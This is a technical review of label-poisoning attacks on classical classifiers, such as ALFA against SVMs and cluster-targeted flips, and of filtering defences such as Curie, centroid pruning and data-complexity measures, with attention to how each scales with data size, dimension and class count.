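# Defences against training-label poisoning, and how well they scale

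## Label poisoning, and what it means for a defence to scale

A classifier learns from a training set of n examples, each of which pairs an input, such as an email or a photograph, with a label that gives the right answer. In label poisoning, also called label flipping, an attacker changes some of the labels to make the resulting model fail, but leaves the inputs unchanged. For example, the attacker might label a spam message as legitimate. The poisoning rate is the share of labels that the attacker has changed.

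Opportunities to poison labels are fairly ordinary. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; first appeared in 2015) mentions collaborative spam filters, which learn from their users' verdicts, so anyone with an account can mislabel their own mail. It also mentions websites that pay workers to run spam campaigns. Researchers who want to detect these campaigns collect training data from the sites, and the sites' administrators can pollute it.

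Random label noise can look the same as poisoning in the data, but a tired annotator makes mistakes regardless of the harm they do, while an attacker looks for the labels that affect the model most. A method that handles random noise well may therefore do badly against an attacker.

Other attacks alter the inputs. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes clean-label attacks, in which the attacker perturbs training images imperceptibly and leaves the labels correct, typically because experts check them. Auditing the labels therefore doesn't help. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training inputs and gives them a chosen label. The trained model then assigns that label to any input containing the trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes backdoor attacks from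 training-only attacks, such as label flipping, because backdoors require access to test inputs. FLIP, a method described in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), blurs this distinction a little because it installs a backdoor by changing only the labels.

Cinà and colleagues classify attackers by goal, knowledge and capability. An indiscriminate attacker wants more errors across all inputs, while a targeted attacker wants particular inputs misclassified without other noticeable effects. A white-box attacker has the training data, the learning algorithm and the model's parameters. An attacker who knows less can collect similar data, train a substitute model, compute label flips against it and hope they also work on the real model. In label poisoning, capability is mostly the number of labels the attacker can change, written r. Tests of defences also need to distinguish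 attackers who don't know about the defence from adaptive attackers, who know about it and plan around it.

### The attack as a two-level problem

Write y for the list of true labels and y′ for the list the victim will train on. The attacker's problem has one optimisation nested inside another:

- **Outer level:** choose y′ to maximise the test error of the model f′, where y′ differs from y in at most r places.
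- **Inner level:** f′ is the model that the victim's learning algorithm returns when it trains on the unchanged inputs with the labels y′.

The attacker has to train a model to score each candidate set of flips. With K classes, there are C(n, r) · (K − 1)^r ways to change exactly r labels, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to pick r examples out of n. For two classes, 300 examples and 20 flips, that is more than 7 × 10³⁰. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), started an exhaustive search for that case and gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation. Choosing flips by looking only at the current model doesn't work well either, because each flip can change the model. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that solves every instance quickly.

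Published attacks are therefore approximations, and they give a lower bound on the damage that the best choice of r flips could do. If a defence withstands a particular attack in an experiment, a more damaging attack with the same r may still exist, and only a proof can rule that out.

### The attacks on support vector machines

Much of the early work studied attacks on the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM separates two classes with the widest possible margin. It can draw curved boundaries using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. One common kernel is the radial basis function (RBF), whose value decreases as the distance between the inputs grows.

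Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* that an attacker could degrade an SVM by changing only its training labels. Their method generated many candidate sets of label flips and kept the set that caused the highest test error. It favoured examples that the clean model classified reliably, since flipping those forces the boundary to move. It also used a randomly drawn hyperplane to coordinate the flips in the two classes so that the boundary would rotate.

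The same paper proposed a defence that corrects the kernel matrix, the n by n table of similarities Kᵢⱼ between all pairs of training examples. In the SVM's training objective, the labels appear only as products yᵢyⱼ that multiply the entries Kᵢⱼ. If each label flips independently with probability μ, the expected product is (1 − 2μ)² yᵢyⱼ for two different examples, while yᵢ² is always 1. The correction therefore multiplies the off-diagonal entries by (1 − 2μ)² (0.64 at μ = 0.1) and leaves the diagonal unchanged, which amounts to extra regularisation. The derivation assumes that labels flip at random, but an attacker has no reason to choose them that way.

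Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's algorithm, ALFA, chooses which labels to flip by looking for a relabelled training set that the original model fits badly and the retrained model fits well. It first trains an SVM on the clean data and records each example's loss under its true label and under the opposite one. It then gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 for how far its label has flipped, and alternates between training an SVM with the weights fixed and solving a linear programme for the best weights within the budget with the SVM fixed. The weights settle after five to ten rounds, and ALFA flips the labels of the r examples with the largest weights. This took about three seconds on 300 examples.

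On two artificial data sets of 100 training points, 20 random flips barely changed the SVMs' error. Twenty flips chosen by ALFA raised the error of an RBF SVM from 3.2% to 32.4% on one and from 5.1% to 40.8% on the other. The same paper also measured, on ten real data sets, what share of the labels an attacker must flip to reduce a two-class SVM to chance accuracy. With 200 training examples and an RBF kernel, the attacker had to flip 2.2% of the labels with ALFA or 6.6% at random on the forest-cover data set covtype, and 12.0% or 31.5% on a9a. Linear SVMs took more flips to defeat, and ALFA was not always the best strategy against them. On a9a, flipping the points farthest from the boundary required 27.1% of the labels, compared with 29.8% for ALFA. The kernel correction of 2011 helped against random noise, but ALFA still badly damaged the corrected SVM.

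These training sets are tiny, and their size affected the results. On a9a, the share of labels ALFA needed to flip rose from 7.7% at 100 examples to 14.1% at 300 with the RBF kernel, but stayed near 30% with the linear kernel. An attack measured on a few hundred examples may therefore overstate the effect of the same poisoning rate on a large set, at least with a flexible kernel.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later added more search methods, including one that lets labels take continuous values and follows the gradient. With 200 training points and 10% of the labels flipped, their strongest attack raised an RBF SVM's error from 2.5% to 21.75%. The RBF kernel did not protect the SVM in these experiments, although earlier theory had suggested that bounded kernels like it protect against small changes in the training data. They argued that a flexible boundary may even be easier for an attacker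 to distort. Other researchers applied label flipping to other linear classifiers, including Paudice and colleagues, who used a greedy attack in 2018. *BadLabel* (2023) extended label flipping to deep networks and many classes. The attacks it reviews from the previous decade had been limited to linear models and two-class tasks.

### Damage measured in 2026

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured how random label flips affect three standard classifiers. One is a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, and the other two are linear models. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), both with ten classes and 784 pixels per image, and drew 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, in per cent.

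| Data set | Model | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05 | 87.65 | 85.90 | 83.00 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00 | 81.25 | 80.45 | 79.05 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75 | 94.20 | 94.40 | 94.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95 | 81.05 | 79.75 | 77.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65 | 71.50 | 70.05 | 70.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55 | 83.85 | 83.95 | 84.35 |

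The linear models lose between five and seven points of accuracy at a poisoning rate of 20%, and the forest loses less than one. With 2,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of half a point to a point, and the experiment used a single random seed, so the forest's losses could well be zero. The linear SVM's slight recovery between 10% and 20% poisoning on Fashion-MNIST is probably noise.

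Khan and Abusaqer chose the examples uniformly at random and gave each one a random wrong label. At a rate of 20%, 80% of a class keeps the right label and the rest is spread over nine others, about 2% each, so a vote among trees can easily recover it. An attacker would concentrate the flips, so these results don't show that forests resist label poisoning.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) shows how much damage a few wrong labels can do when they are concentrated in one class. The attack relabelled 48 trucks as cars in a sound classifier's training data, 0.5% of the set. The model then classified trucks as cars 95.7% of the time, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, the same as without the attack. Trucks made up about 3% of the training data, or some 290 examples, so the attack relabelled roughly one truck in six. If the test data have the same mix, even misclassifying every truck lowers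 overall accuracy by at most about three points. Average accuracy, the measure used in most of the experiments on defences, would therefore barely change under such an attack.

### Five questions about scaling

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) wrote in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* that four older families of defence (clustering filters, data-complexity filters, relabelling by nearest neighbours and randomised label smoothing) "do not scale well to high-dimensional or large datasets". Whether this is true of each family depends on which quantity is meant to grow.

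At least five different things can:

1. **Size:** how do time and memory grow with the number of examples, n?
2. **Dimension:** do distances between examples stay useful as the number of input coordinates, d, grows?
3. **Classes:** does the method work for K classes, or only for two?
4. **Models:** which kinds of model does it protect?
5. **Guarantee:** if it comes with a proof, how large a share of the labels does the proof cover?

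A defence can do well on one of these and fail on another, and the remedy differs from case to case.

#### Time and memory

The usual obstacle is the kernel matrix. It has n² entries, and at 8 bytes each the memory grows like this:

| Training examples | Kernel matrix |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.2 GB |
| 60,000 (all of MNIST's training set) | 28.8 GB |
| 1.28 million (ImageNet) | about 13 TB |

A laptop can hold the smallest of these, and a large server can hold the middle one. Storing only half of the symmetric matrix, in 4-byte numbers, reduces the ImageNet figure to about 3.3 TB, still far more than a single accelerator can hold in memory.

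Many defences never need the whole table, though. A nearest-neighbour method has to compare all pairs, but it can do so in blocks and keep only the k closest neighbours of each example. For k = 10 and 1.28 million examples, that is about 100 MB of distances. The comparisons take about n² times d multiplications. If a trained network first converts each image's raw pixels into a feature embedding, a vector of, say, 768 numbers, the total is 1.3 × 10¹⁵ multiplications. An accelerator that sustains 10¹⁴ a second would need 13 seconds for the arithmetic alone, and a machine a thousand times slower would need three and a half hours. Even on raw colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with some 150,000 coordinates each, the accelerator would finish in about 40 minutes. At this size, quadratic memory is therefore a much more serious obstacle than quadratic time. Methods that repeat the comparison many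 times, or retrain a model at every step, take longer.

#### Distances in many dimensions

Defences that compare an example with its neighbours rely on distance to tell near examples from far ones. In high dimensions, distances can become too similar for this, which is probably the best-known reason for doubting such methods.

The simplest case shows why. Take two random points with d independent coordinates, each Gaussian with variance 1. The difference in one coordinate has variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. Adding up d of these gives a squared distance with mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). The relative spread, standard deviation over mean, is

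√(8d) / 2d = √(2/d).

At d = 2 this is 1.0, so some pairs are many times farther apart than others. At d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, it is about 0.05, and nearly every pair has a squared distance within 10 or 15 per cent of the average, an effect called distance concentration. *The Exploitation of Distance Distributions for Clustering* (2021) restates a 1999 theorem by Beyer and colleagues that, under broad conditions, the difference between a point's distances to its nearest and farthest neighbours becomes negligible relative to those distances. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) measures the same effect as a fall in relative contrast, which compares the distances to the farthest and nearest neighbours, and warns that small disturbances can then change which neighbour a search returns.

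Distances concentrate less in real data, because the coordinates depend on one another. Neighbouring pixels tend to be dark or bright together, so an image with 784 pixels has far fewer than 784 independent ways to vary. For Gaussian data with correlated coordinates, let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along the principal directions. The same calculation gives a relative spread of √(2/D), where D = (Σλ)² / Σλ². If 20 directions carry all the variance in equal parts, D is 20 and the spread is 0.32, however many pixels the image has. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) also finds, by its own analysis, that dependence between dimensions slows the concentration. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) points out that nearest-neighbour classifiers still reach reasonable accuracy on high-dimensional data, where full concentration would have reduced them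 to guessing. It notes that many such data sets have a low intrinsic dimension (the number of dimensions in which the data really vary).

Class structure helps too, even when the coordinates are independent. Suppose two classes of the Gaussian points above have centres a distance Δ apart. Squared distances then average 2d + Δ² between classes and 2d within a class. At d = 784 the standard deviation of the squared distance within a class is about 79, so Δ² = 160 puts the cross-class average two standard deviations above the within-class average. This requires a shift of only 0.45 in each coordinate and makes the average squared distance about 10% larger. The labels of the nearest neighbours carry a lot of information even though the contrast is poor by the usual measure.

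*The Curse Revisited* (2021) gives an example with noisy data in which the expected relative contrast goes to zero in every case considered. In some of those cases, a point's nearest neighbour is still very likely to be its true neighbour, but in others the noise prevents this. A low relative contrast is therefore weak evidence against a neighbour-based defence. Checking how often neighbours share the correct label in the data in question is more informative.

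#### Classes and models

A defence that relabels suspicious examples has to choose among K − 1 alternative labels when there are K classes, instead of just one when there are two. Each class also has fewer examples. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit and ImageNet about 1,280 per class, so a fixed number of flips aimed at one class affects a larger share of it in ImageNet. SVM methods usually handle many classes by training one classifier per class against the rest, which multiplies the work by K.

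The kind of model matters mostly for theory. Training an SVM is a convex problem, so an algorithm can find the exact optimum, and an attacker or defender can calculate how it shifts when a label changes. Goldblum and colleagues note that the early two-level attacks relied on this. For neural networks, researchers had to approximate the inner level with a few steps of gradient descent. Defences also differ in which models they work with. A filter that cleans the data before training can in principle be used with any model, although tests on linear SVMs alone are weak evidence of how much it helps a deep network. The kernel correction of 2011 applies only to methods that have a kernel matrix.

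#### The share of labels under guarantee

Some defences come with a pointwise certificate, a proof that a given prediction would stay the same if an attacker changed up to r training labels. Whether r is large depends on the size of the training set. A certificate for 100 changes covers about 0.8% of the labels in a set of 13,000, and less than 0.01% of ImageNet's.

The largest shares of poisoned training data that defences can certify against so far tend to come from easy tasks. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) certifies predictions against changes to as much as 3.5% of the training set when the task is telling the digit 1 from the digit 7. That is about 455 images if the training set is the usual one of about 13,000. The guarantee covers attackers who alter inputs and labels together. The method trains many models on small random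 samples of the data, adds heavy noise to both inputs and labels, and takes a vote. The noise masks the attacker's changes but also makes each model less accurate, and on a harder task the votes become too close to certify as large a share. For comparison, the truck attack changed 0.5% of the labels, and ALFA needed to change 10% to reduce RBF SVMs to guessing on many of its data sets.

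## Filtering by clusters: Curie and reduced nearest neighbours

When an attacker flips a label, the input stays among other inputs of its true class. Clustering filters exploit this by grouping the training inputs without using the labels, then removing the examples whose labels differ from the rest of their group.

### How Curie works

Laishram and Phoha (2016), in *Curie*, designed such a filter for systems that retrain periodically on newly collected data, such as a login system that recognises people by the way they move. The filter cleans the new data just before each retraining, in five steps:

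1. Project the inputs onto their main directions of variation, using principal component analysis (PCA).
2. Group the projected inputs with a clustering algorithm called DBSCAN.
3. Return to the full inputs and append the label as an extra coordinate. With two classes, coded 0 and 1, this coordinate is either 0 or ω, a weight that the defender chooses.
4. Score each example by its mean squared distance to the members of its cluster, including the label coordinate.
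5. Standardise the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, both taken over the whole data set. Drop every example whose standardised score exceeds a threshold θ.

Laishram and Phoha set θ to 1.645, which would cut off the top 5% of a normal distribution. The filter therefore usually drops some examples even when nobody has attacked.

Ester, Kriegel and colleagues (1996) introduced DBSCAN in *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise*. It has two settings, a radius ε and a minimum number of points, minPts. A point with at least minPts points within distance ε, counting itself, is a core point. The algorithm goes through the data until it finds a core point, starts a cluster there and adds everything within ε. If an added point is also a core point, the algorithm adds its neighbours too, and so on until the cluster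 stops growing. Points in no cluster count as noise. Laishram and Phoha chose DBSCAN because clusters can take any shape and the user doesn't have to fix their number in advance.

A cluster of five points shows what the label coordinate adds. Four points are at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and the fifth is at its centre. All five belong to class 0, but the attacker has relabelled the centre point as class 1. The table gives the scores without the label coordinate and with it, at ω = 2.

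| Point | Score without label | Standardised | Score with label | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre (flipped) | 0.4 | −2.0 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Each corner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 | −0.5 |

The flipped point is the most typical member of the cluster by position, so an outlier detector that used only position would never pick it. The label coordinate adds ω² = 4 to its squared distance from each of the other four points. This raises its standardised score above 1.645, so Curie drops it and keeps the corners.

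### Choosing the weight

The label is a single coordinate, and it has to make a visible difference to a distance that may include hundreds of others. Write icd for the mean squared distance within a cluster before the label is appended, and ρ for the share of poisoned points. A flipped point has a different label from about 1 − ρ of its cluster, so the label coordinate adds (1 − ρ)ω² to its score. Laishram and Phoha require this to multiply the score by at least θ:

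icd + (1 − ρ)ω² ≥ θ · icd, which gives ω² ≥ (θ − 1) / (1 − ρ) · icd.

The defender uses the largest icd of any cluster so that the condition holds for every cluster. (The paper's main text has θ² − 1 where the algebra in its appendix gives θ − 1.) With θ = 1.645 and ρ = 0.02, the weight must be at least 0.81 times the square root of the largest icd.

For independent coordinates with variance 1, icd is 2d, so the required weight ω grows as √d, from 1.6 at d = 2 to 32 at d = 784. This is a minor obstacle because the defender can estimate icd from the data and scale ω to match.

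The derivation treats θ as a ratio between two distances, but the algorithm uses θ as a threshold on standardised scores, which depend on how much the scores vary. For independent coordinates, the standard deviation of the scores grows as √d, more slowly than the scores themselves. At d = 784 with 2% of the labels flipped, a weight of about 8 is enough to lift a typical flipped point over the threshold, so the published condition is stricter than necessary in this case.

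Standardising also limits the share of flipped labels the filter can handle, however large the weight ω. Suppose each cluster contains one class and the attacker has flipped a share q of its labels. As ω grows, the standardised score of a flipped point approaches √((1 − q)/q). This score shrinks as flipped labels become more common, and it falls below 1.645 once q exceeds 27%.

Laishram and Phoha tested a range of label weights (ω) on 2,500 images of the digits 0 and 1, to which they added 50 poisoned points. A linear SVM reached 95.7% accuracy without a filter. With Curie, it reached 94.8% at ω = 1, 96.1% at ω = 10, 99.0% at ω = 100 and 99.2% at weights from 1,000 to 5,000. The failure at ω = 1 makes sense because pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a different label counted for no more than a difference of one grey level in one pixel.

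At ω = 10,000, accuracy fell to 91.7%, worse than with no filter. The paper concludes that Curie is not very sensitive to the weight, which is fair for the middle of the range, but it doesn't explain this drop. Clusters that contain both digits might be responsible, since a heavily weighted label coordinate gives high scores to clean images in them. But some of the loss should then have appeared at ω = 5,000 too.

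### The cost of clustering

As defined, the score compares each example with every member of its cluster, which takes on the order of n² comparisons when clusters are large. The published algorithm avoids this by comparing each example with ten randomly chosen members. But the exact scores can be computed without sampling in about n · d operations, because the mean squared distance from a point to a cluster's members equals its squared distance to the cluster's centre plus a constant for that cluster.

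DBSCAN needs the most computation, because it searches for the neighbours of every point. If each search scans the whole data set, the total is about n² · d operations. A spatial index, a tree that stores nearby points together, can let a search skip most of the data. Ester and colleagues estimated in 1996 that such an index would make the average running time proportional to n log n.

All four withdrew that estimate in *DBSCAN Revisited, Revisited* (Schubert, Sander and colleagues, 2017), because no index guarantees searches that fast. They accepted Gan and Tao's proof that, under a widely believed conjecture, any algorithm that computes DBSCAN's clusters in three or more dimensions needs at least on the order of n^(4/3) steps in the worst case. But they noted that indexes still speed up many practical applications considerably. *Faster DB-scan and HDB-scan in Low-Dimensional Euclidean Spaces*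 (2017) explains that ε is usually small, so each search returns few points. With a large ε, the lists of neighbours can contain on the order of n² entries, which no index can reduce.

Indexes become less useful as the dimension rises. *Fast Density Estimation for Density-based Clustering Methods* (2021) analyses points spread evenly through a cube. With more dimensions, the points lie farther apart, so the search radius has to grow. Once the radius exceeds half the cube's side, each search of a k-d tree, a common index, must visit at least half of the points.

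Algorithms with better worst-case times also lose their advantage in high dimensions. *On Metric DBSCAN with Low Doubling Dimension* (2020) notes that the exponents of two such algorithms approach 2 as the dimension grows. One of them takes roughly n^(2 − 2/(d+2)) steps, which is n^1.5 in two dimensions. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, it would take only about 3% fewer steps than n², even ignoring its extra logarithmic factors.

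Current hardware can often handle n² comparisons anyway. In *Scalable Density-based Clustering with Random Projections*, Xu and Pham (2024) ran DBSCAN on all 70,000 MNIST images. The fastest exact method scanned the whole data set for every search and took 71 to 86 seconds on a 32-core machine. Their own exact implementation took about 28 minutes on 1.77 million sensor readings of 51 coordinates each.

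The DBSCAN implementation in the Python library scikit-learn ran out of memory on the sensor data. Schubert and colleagues explain that this version first stores the neighbours of every point, whereas the original algorithm handles one point at a time. The memory problem therefore comes from the implementation, not the algorithm.

Approximate methods can handle much larger data sets. Xu and Pham's version of DBSCAN uses random projections to find likely neighbours and measures distances only to those. It clustered MNIST in under a second, matching the true digits as well as exact DBSCAN did, and handled 8.1 million images of digits in 7 to 15 minutes. *Scalable Varied-Density Clustering via Graph Propagation* (2025) also uses approximate neighbours to cluster large, high-dimensional data sets. With methods like these, the size of a data set is no longer a good reason on its own to rule out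 a filter like Curie.

### Clusters in many dimensions

High dimension also makes the radius ε hard to choose. As distances become more alike, a slightly smaller radius can leave most points without neighbours, and a slightly larger one can merge everything into one cluster. When Xu and Pham raised ε from 0.005 to 0.01 on the sensor data, the agreement between clusters and true classes fell from 47% to 37%. They measured agreement by normalised mutual information, which is 0% for unrelated groupings and 100% for identical ones. *Unimodal Strategies in Density-Based Clustering* (2025) still describes ε as hard to tune in high dimensions.

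On MNIST, the best agreement Xu and Pham found was 43%, which is not enough to tell whether the clusters would be good enough for Curie. Curie can still compare each example with others of its class if DBSCAN splits one digit into several clusters, but if DBSCAN merges two digits, a clean label may disagree with half of its cluster. Xu and Pham's plot of the density structure showed four clear clusters for the ten digits, so DBSCAN probably merges some digits or leaves many images as noise. Laishram and Phoha do not explain how Curie treats noise points.

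Curie reduces the problem of high dimension by running DBSCAN on a PCA projection instead of the raw pixels. With only a few components, ε is easier to choose and a spatial index may work again. Laishram and Phoha don't report how many components they kept, or their values of ε and minPts, so it's hard to tell how much their results depended on these choices. PCA can also discard directions that separate the classes, because it keeps those in which the inputs vary most.

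PCA helps most when the data vary in only a few directions. *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) found that the accuracy of most defences it tested, which included DBSCAN filtering, depended more on the number of these directions (the intrinsic dimension) than on the number of coordinates.

### Curie's results on MNIST

Laishram and Phoha tested Curie on two small subsets of MNIST, one with 2,500 images of the digits 0 and 1 and the other with 4,500 images of 0, 1 and 2. They added between 25 and 125 poisoned points to each and trained linear SVMs with and without the filter. For the three-digit set, they used a version of Curie with one fewer label coordinate than classes.

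The results in the table are percentages from ten-fold cross-validation. The false positive rate is the share of negative examples that the classifier accepts as positive. In a login system, this would be the share of intruders who are let in.

| Points added | Two digits: accuracy, no filter | With Curie | Two digits: false positives, no filter | With Curie | Three digits: accuracy, no filter | With Curie |
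|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| 25 | 95.8 | 99.1 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| 50 | 95.7 | 99.1 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| 75 | 93.4 | 99.1 | 12.8 | 1.7 | 95.7 | 97.0 |
| 100 | 90.5 | 98.9 | 15.4 | 2.2 | 93.3 | 96.5 |
| 125 | 85.1 | 99.0 | 22.1 | 1.9 | 91.8 | 96.1 |

With two digits, Curie removed almost all of the damage. With three, it removed most of the damage, but accuracy still fell by 1.5 percentage points, even though the same number of added data points made up a smaller share of the data (2.8% at most, compared with 5%). On clean data, the filter lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points in both cases.

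These are easy tests. Zeros and ones look very different, so their clusters are unlikely to overlap much. The paper compares Curie only with no defence and doesn't make clear whether the test folds contained poisoned points. If they did, part of the improvement comes from removing wrong labels from the test data.

The attack, from a 2012 paper by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, also goes beyond label poisoning. It adds mislabelled points, then moves their inputs to where they do the most harm. An attacker who can only flip labels has less freedom. But moving a point might make it easier to detect, although Laishram and Phoha observed that the visible outliers in their data were not the poisoned points.

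The attacker in these tests knew everything about the SVM but did not take Curie into account. Laishram and Phoha acknowledge that an adaptive attacker would look for points that pass the filter and still harm the classifier, but leave open whether such points exist. Bal and colleagues later tested Curie on film reviews, each represented by 768 numbers, and found that an SVM defended by Curie was barely more accurate than an undefended one.

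### An attack on whole clusters

Curie works when flipped labels are a minority in their cluster. An attacker can make them the majority by concentrating the flips. *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models* (Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack based on this idea.

The attack uses a synthetic reduced nearest neighbour classifier. An ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier keeps every training example and gives a new input the label of the closest one. The reduced version keeps a small number of artificial points, called centroids, each with its own label. Training resembles k-means clustering in that it alternates between assigning each example to its closest centroid and moving the centroids, but it moves them to reduce classification errors. Each centroid takes the most common label among the examples assigned to it.

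The attacker first trains such a model on clean data, then:

1. counts how many labels would have to change in each cluster to give its centroid a wrong label, which is just over half of them;
2. sorts the clusters by this cost;
3. starts with the cheapest cluster and changes half of its labels plus one to the label that is rarest there, then moves on to the next until the budget runs out.

Training takes about n · d · c operations for c centroids, and choosing the flips takes one more pass through the data and a sort of the clusters. The method needs far less computation than attacks that retrain the victim's model many times, and it works for any number of classes.

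Tavallali and colleagues prove that, with the centroids fixed, the attack can add at most two errors on the correctly labelled training set for each label it flips. For example, in a cluster of 100 examples, 51 flips change the centroid's label, and the model then misclassifies all 100. The bound applies only to this kind of model.

The attack affects small groups within the data most, because small clusters are the easiest to take over. Tavallali and colleagues tested it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and two smaller data sets, pendigits and satimage, against several kinds of model, including decision trees, SVMs and boosted trees. They compared it with random flips and with flips near the decision boundary, but not with ALFA. They judged each attack by the error of the model that withstood it best, and by this measure their attack produced the highest error or tied for it.

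They didn't test Curie against this attack either, but its scoring rule makes the likely outcome fairly clear. In a cluster where just over half of the labels are wrong, clean and flipped examples have about the same number of neighbours with a different label, so their scores are almost equal. Both scores are much higher than those in untouched clusters. With a heavy weight, Curie would drop the entire cluster, as long as the attacked clusters made up less than about 27% of the data. The model would then train without any examples of that group, which may achieve the attacker's aim just as well.

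### Filtering with centroids

Tavallali and colleagues' defence uses the same kind of model, with two additions. First, each centroid gets a confidence radius, and the training procedure treats examples beyond it as malicious. The objective counts an example as an error if it lies outside the radius, or if it lies inside with the wrong label. It also adds a small penalty that grows with the radius. A mislabelled example at the edge counts as one error either way, so the procedure can reduce the penalty by shrinking the radius to exclude it. When the procedure moves the centroid, it ignores examples outside the radius.

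The second addition is a pruning step that removes whole centroids and their training examples. It uses the Gini index, which measures how mixed the labels in a cluster are. For two labels, the index is 0 when all agree and 0.5 when they split evenly, so a cluster with 51% flipped labels stands out. The defender tries 15 cut-offs between 0.2 and 0.9, retrains with each, and keeps the one with the lowest error on a validation set whose labels are known to be correct. In the experiments, this set was 8% the size of the training set.

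An adaptive attacker could get around the pruning by flipping every label in a cluster. This takes about twice as many flips, but the labels then all match, so the Gini index is 0 and no cut-off would remove the cluster. The clean validation set doesn't help, because the defender only uses it to choose between cut-offs.

The defence scales well with the number of examples. Each round takes about n · d · c operations to compare examples with centroids, plus n log n to sort distances and set the radii. The method handles many classes directly and doesn't need a table of all pairs of examples, but pruning multiplies the training time by the number of cut-offs. Bal and colleagues' objection that clustering filters don't scale to large data sets does not apply to this method's running time.

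High dimension affects its two parts differently. The earlier example had two Gaussian classes with 784 independent coordinates and centres a distance Δ apart, where Δ² = 160. For a point in the first class, the squared distance to the wrong centre exceeds the squared distance to the right one by 160 on average, with a standard deviation of 2Δ, or about 25. The part of the squared distance that grows with d is the same for both centres and cancels out, so choosing the nearest centroid still works if each centroid lies close to the true centre of its class.

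The confidence radius doesn't benefit in the same way. Points in this example lie about 28 units from their own centre, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Flipping a label doesn't move the point, so clean and flipped examples are equally likely to fall outside any given radius. Distances vary more among real images, but the radius can still only remove flipped labels near the edge of a cluster.

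In the main experiments, the attacker used 30 centroids. The defended model had a lower test error than decision trees, boosted trees, an RBF classifier and k-means, and improved on the undefended centroid model by up to two or three percentage points. When the attacker used 60 centroids, the defended model did better than the other models or about as well as the best of them.

Tavallali and colleagues state in their introduction that the defence finds up to 80% of the flipped labels, but their experiments show at most about 70%. They also report a true positive rate of 50% to 60%, which is apparently the share of removed examples whose labels were wrong. If so, finding 70 flipped labels means also discarding about 50 to 70 correctly labelled examples.

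## Filtering by data complexity

A flipped label usually makes a classification problem harder, because it places an example labelled as one class among examples of another. Complexity measures quantify this difficulty using only the training data. A 2018 filter uses them to find flipped labels. For each example, it removes that example and its nearest neighbours, then measures the complexity of the remaining data. If the complexity falls, the example is suspect. Unlike Curie, the filter does not need to cluster the data first.

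### Three measures

*How Complex is your classification problem?* (Lorena, Garcia and colleagues, 2018) surveys 22 complexity measures, many of which come from Ho and Basu (2002). Three of them, F1, N2 and N3, are enough to show how such a filter works. For all three, a higher value means a harder problem.

F1 depends on the single feature that separates the classes best. For each feature, let μ be its overall mean, μ_c its mean in class c, and n_c the number of examples in that class. Then

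r = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ (x − μ_c)², and F1 = 1 / (1 + largest r),

where the upper sum runs over the classes and the lower one over all examples, each compared with the mean of its own class.

N2 equals R / (1 + R), where R is the sum of every example's distance to its nearest neighbour with the same label, divided by the sum of every example's distance to its nearest neighbour with a different label.

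N3 is the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier on the training data, when it predicts each example's label from the closest other example.

In a simple example, eight points lie on a line, with class A at 0, 2, 3 and 5 and class B at 12, 14, 15 and 17. An attacker relabels the point at 3 as B.

| Measure | Correct labels | Point at 3 flipped |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| N2 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
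| N3 | 0 | 0.375 |

The single flip causes three errors in N3. The flipped point has a different label from its nearest neighbour, the point at 2, and the points at 2 and 5 have the flipped point as their nearest neighbour.

Real data behave similarly. Garcia, de Carvalho and Lorena (2015), in *Effect of label noise in the complexity of classification problems*, studied how label noise changes these measures. According to Lorena and colleagues, F1, N2 and N3 were among the measures that captured the noise well. Chang, Dost and colleagues (2023), in *Poison is Not Traceless*, studied deliberate attacks and found that several measures already shift when ALFA flips 5% of the labels. Accuracy on the poisoned training data hardly changes, so someone who monitored only that accuracy would miss the attack.

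### Why the neighbours go too

With one flipped label, removing neighbours seems unnecessary. Removing only the point at 3 reduces N3 to zero, and removing any other single point does not.

But suppose the attacker flips the points at 2 and 3. They are each other's nearest neighbours and now share the same wrong label, so N3 is only 0.25. Removing only one of them raises N3 to 0.43, because the other's nearest neighbour then has a different label. Removing both brings N3 to zero. A filter that tested one example at a time would therefore keep both flipped points.

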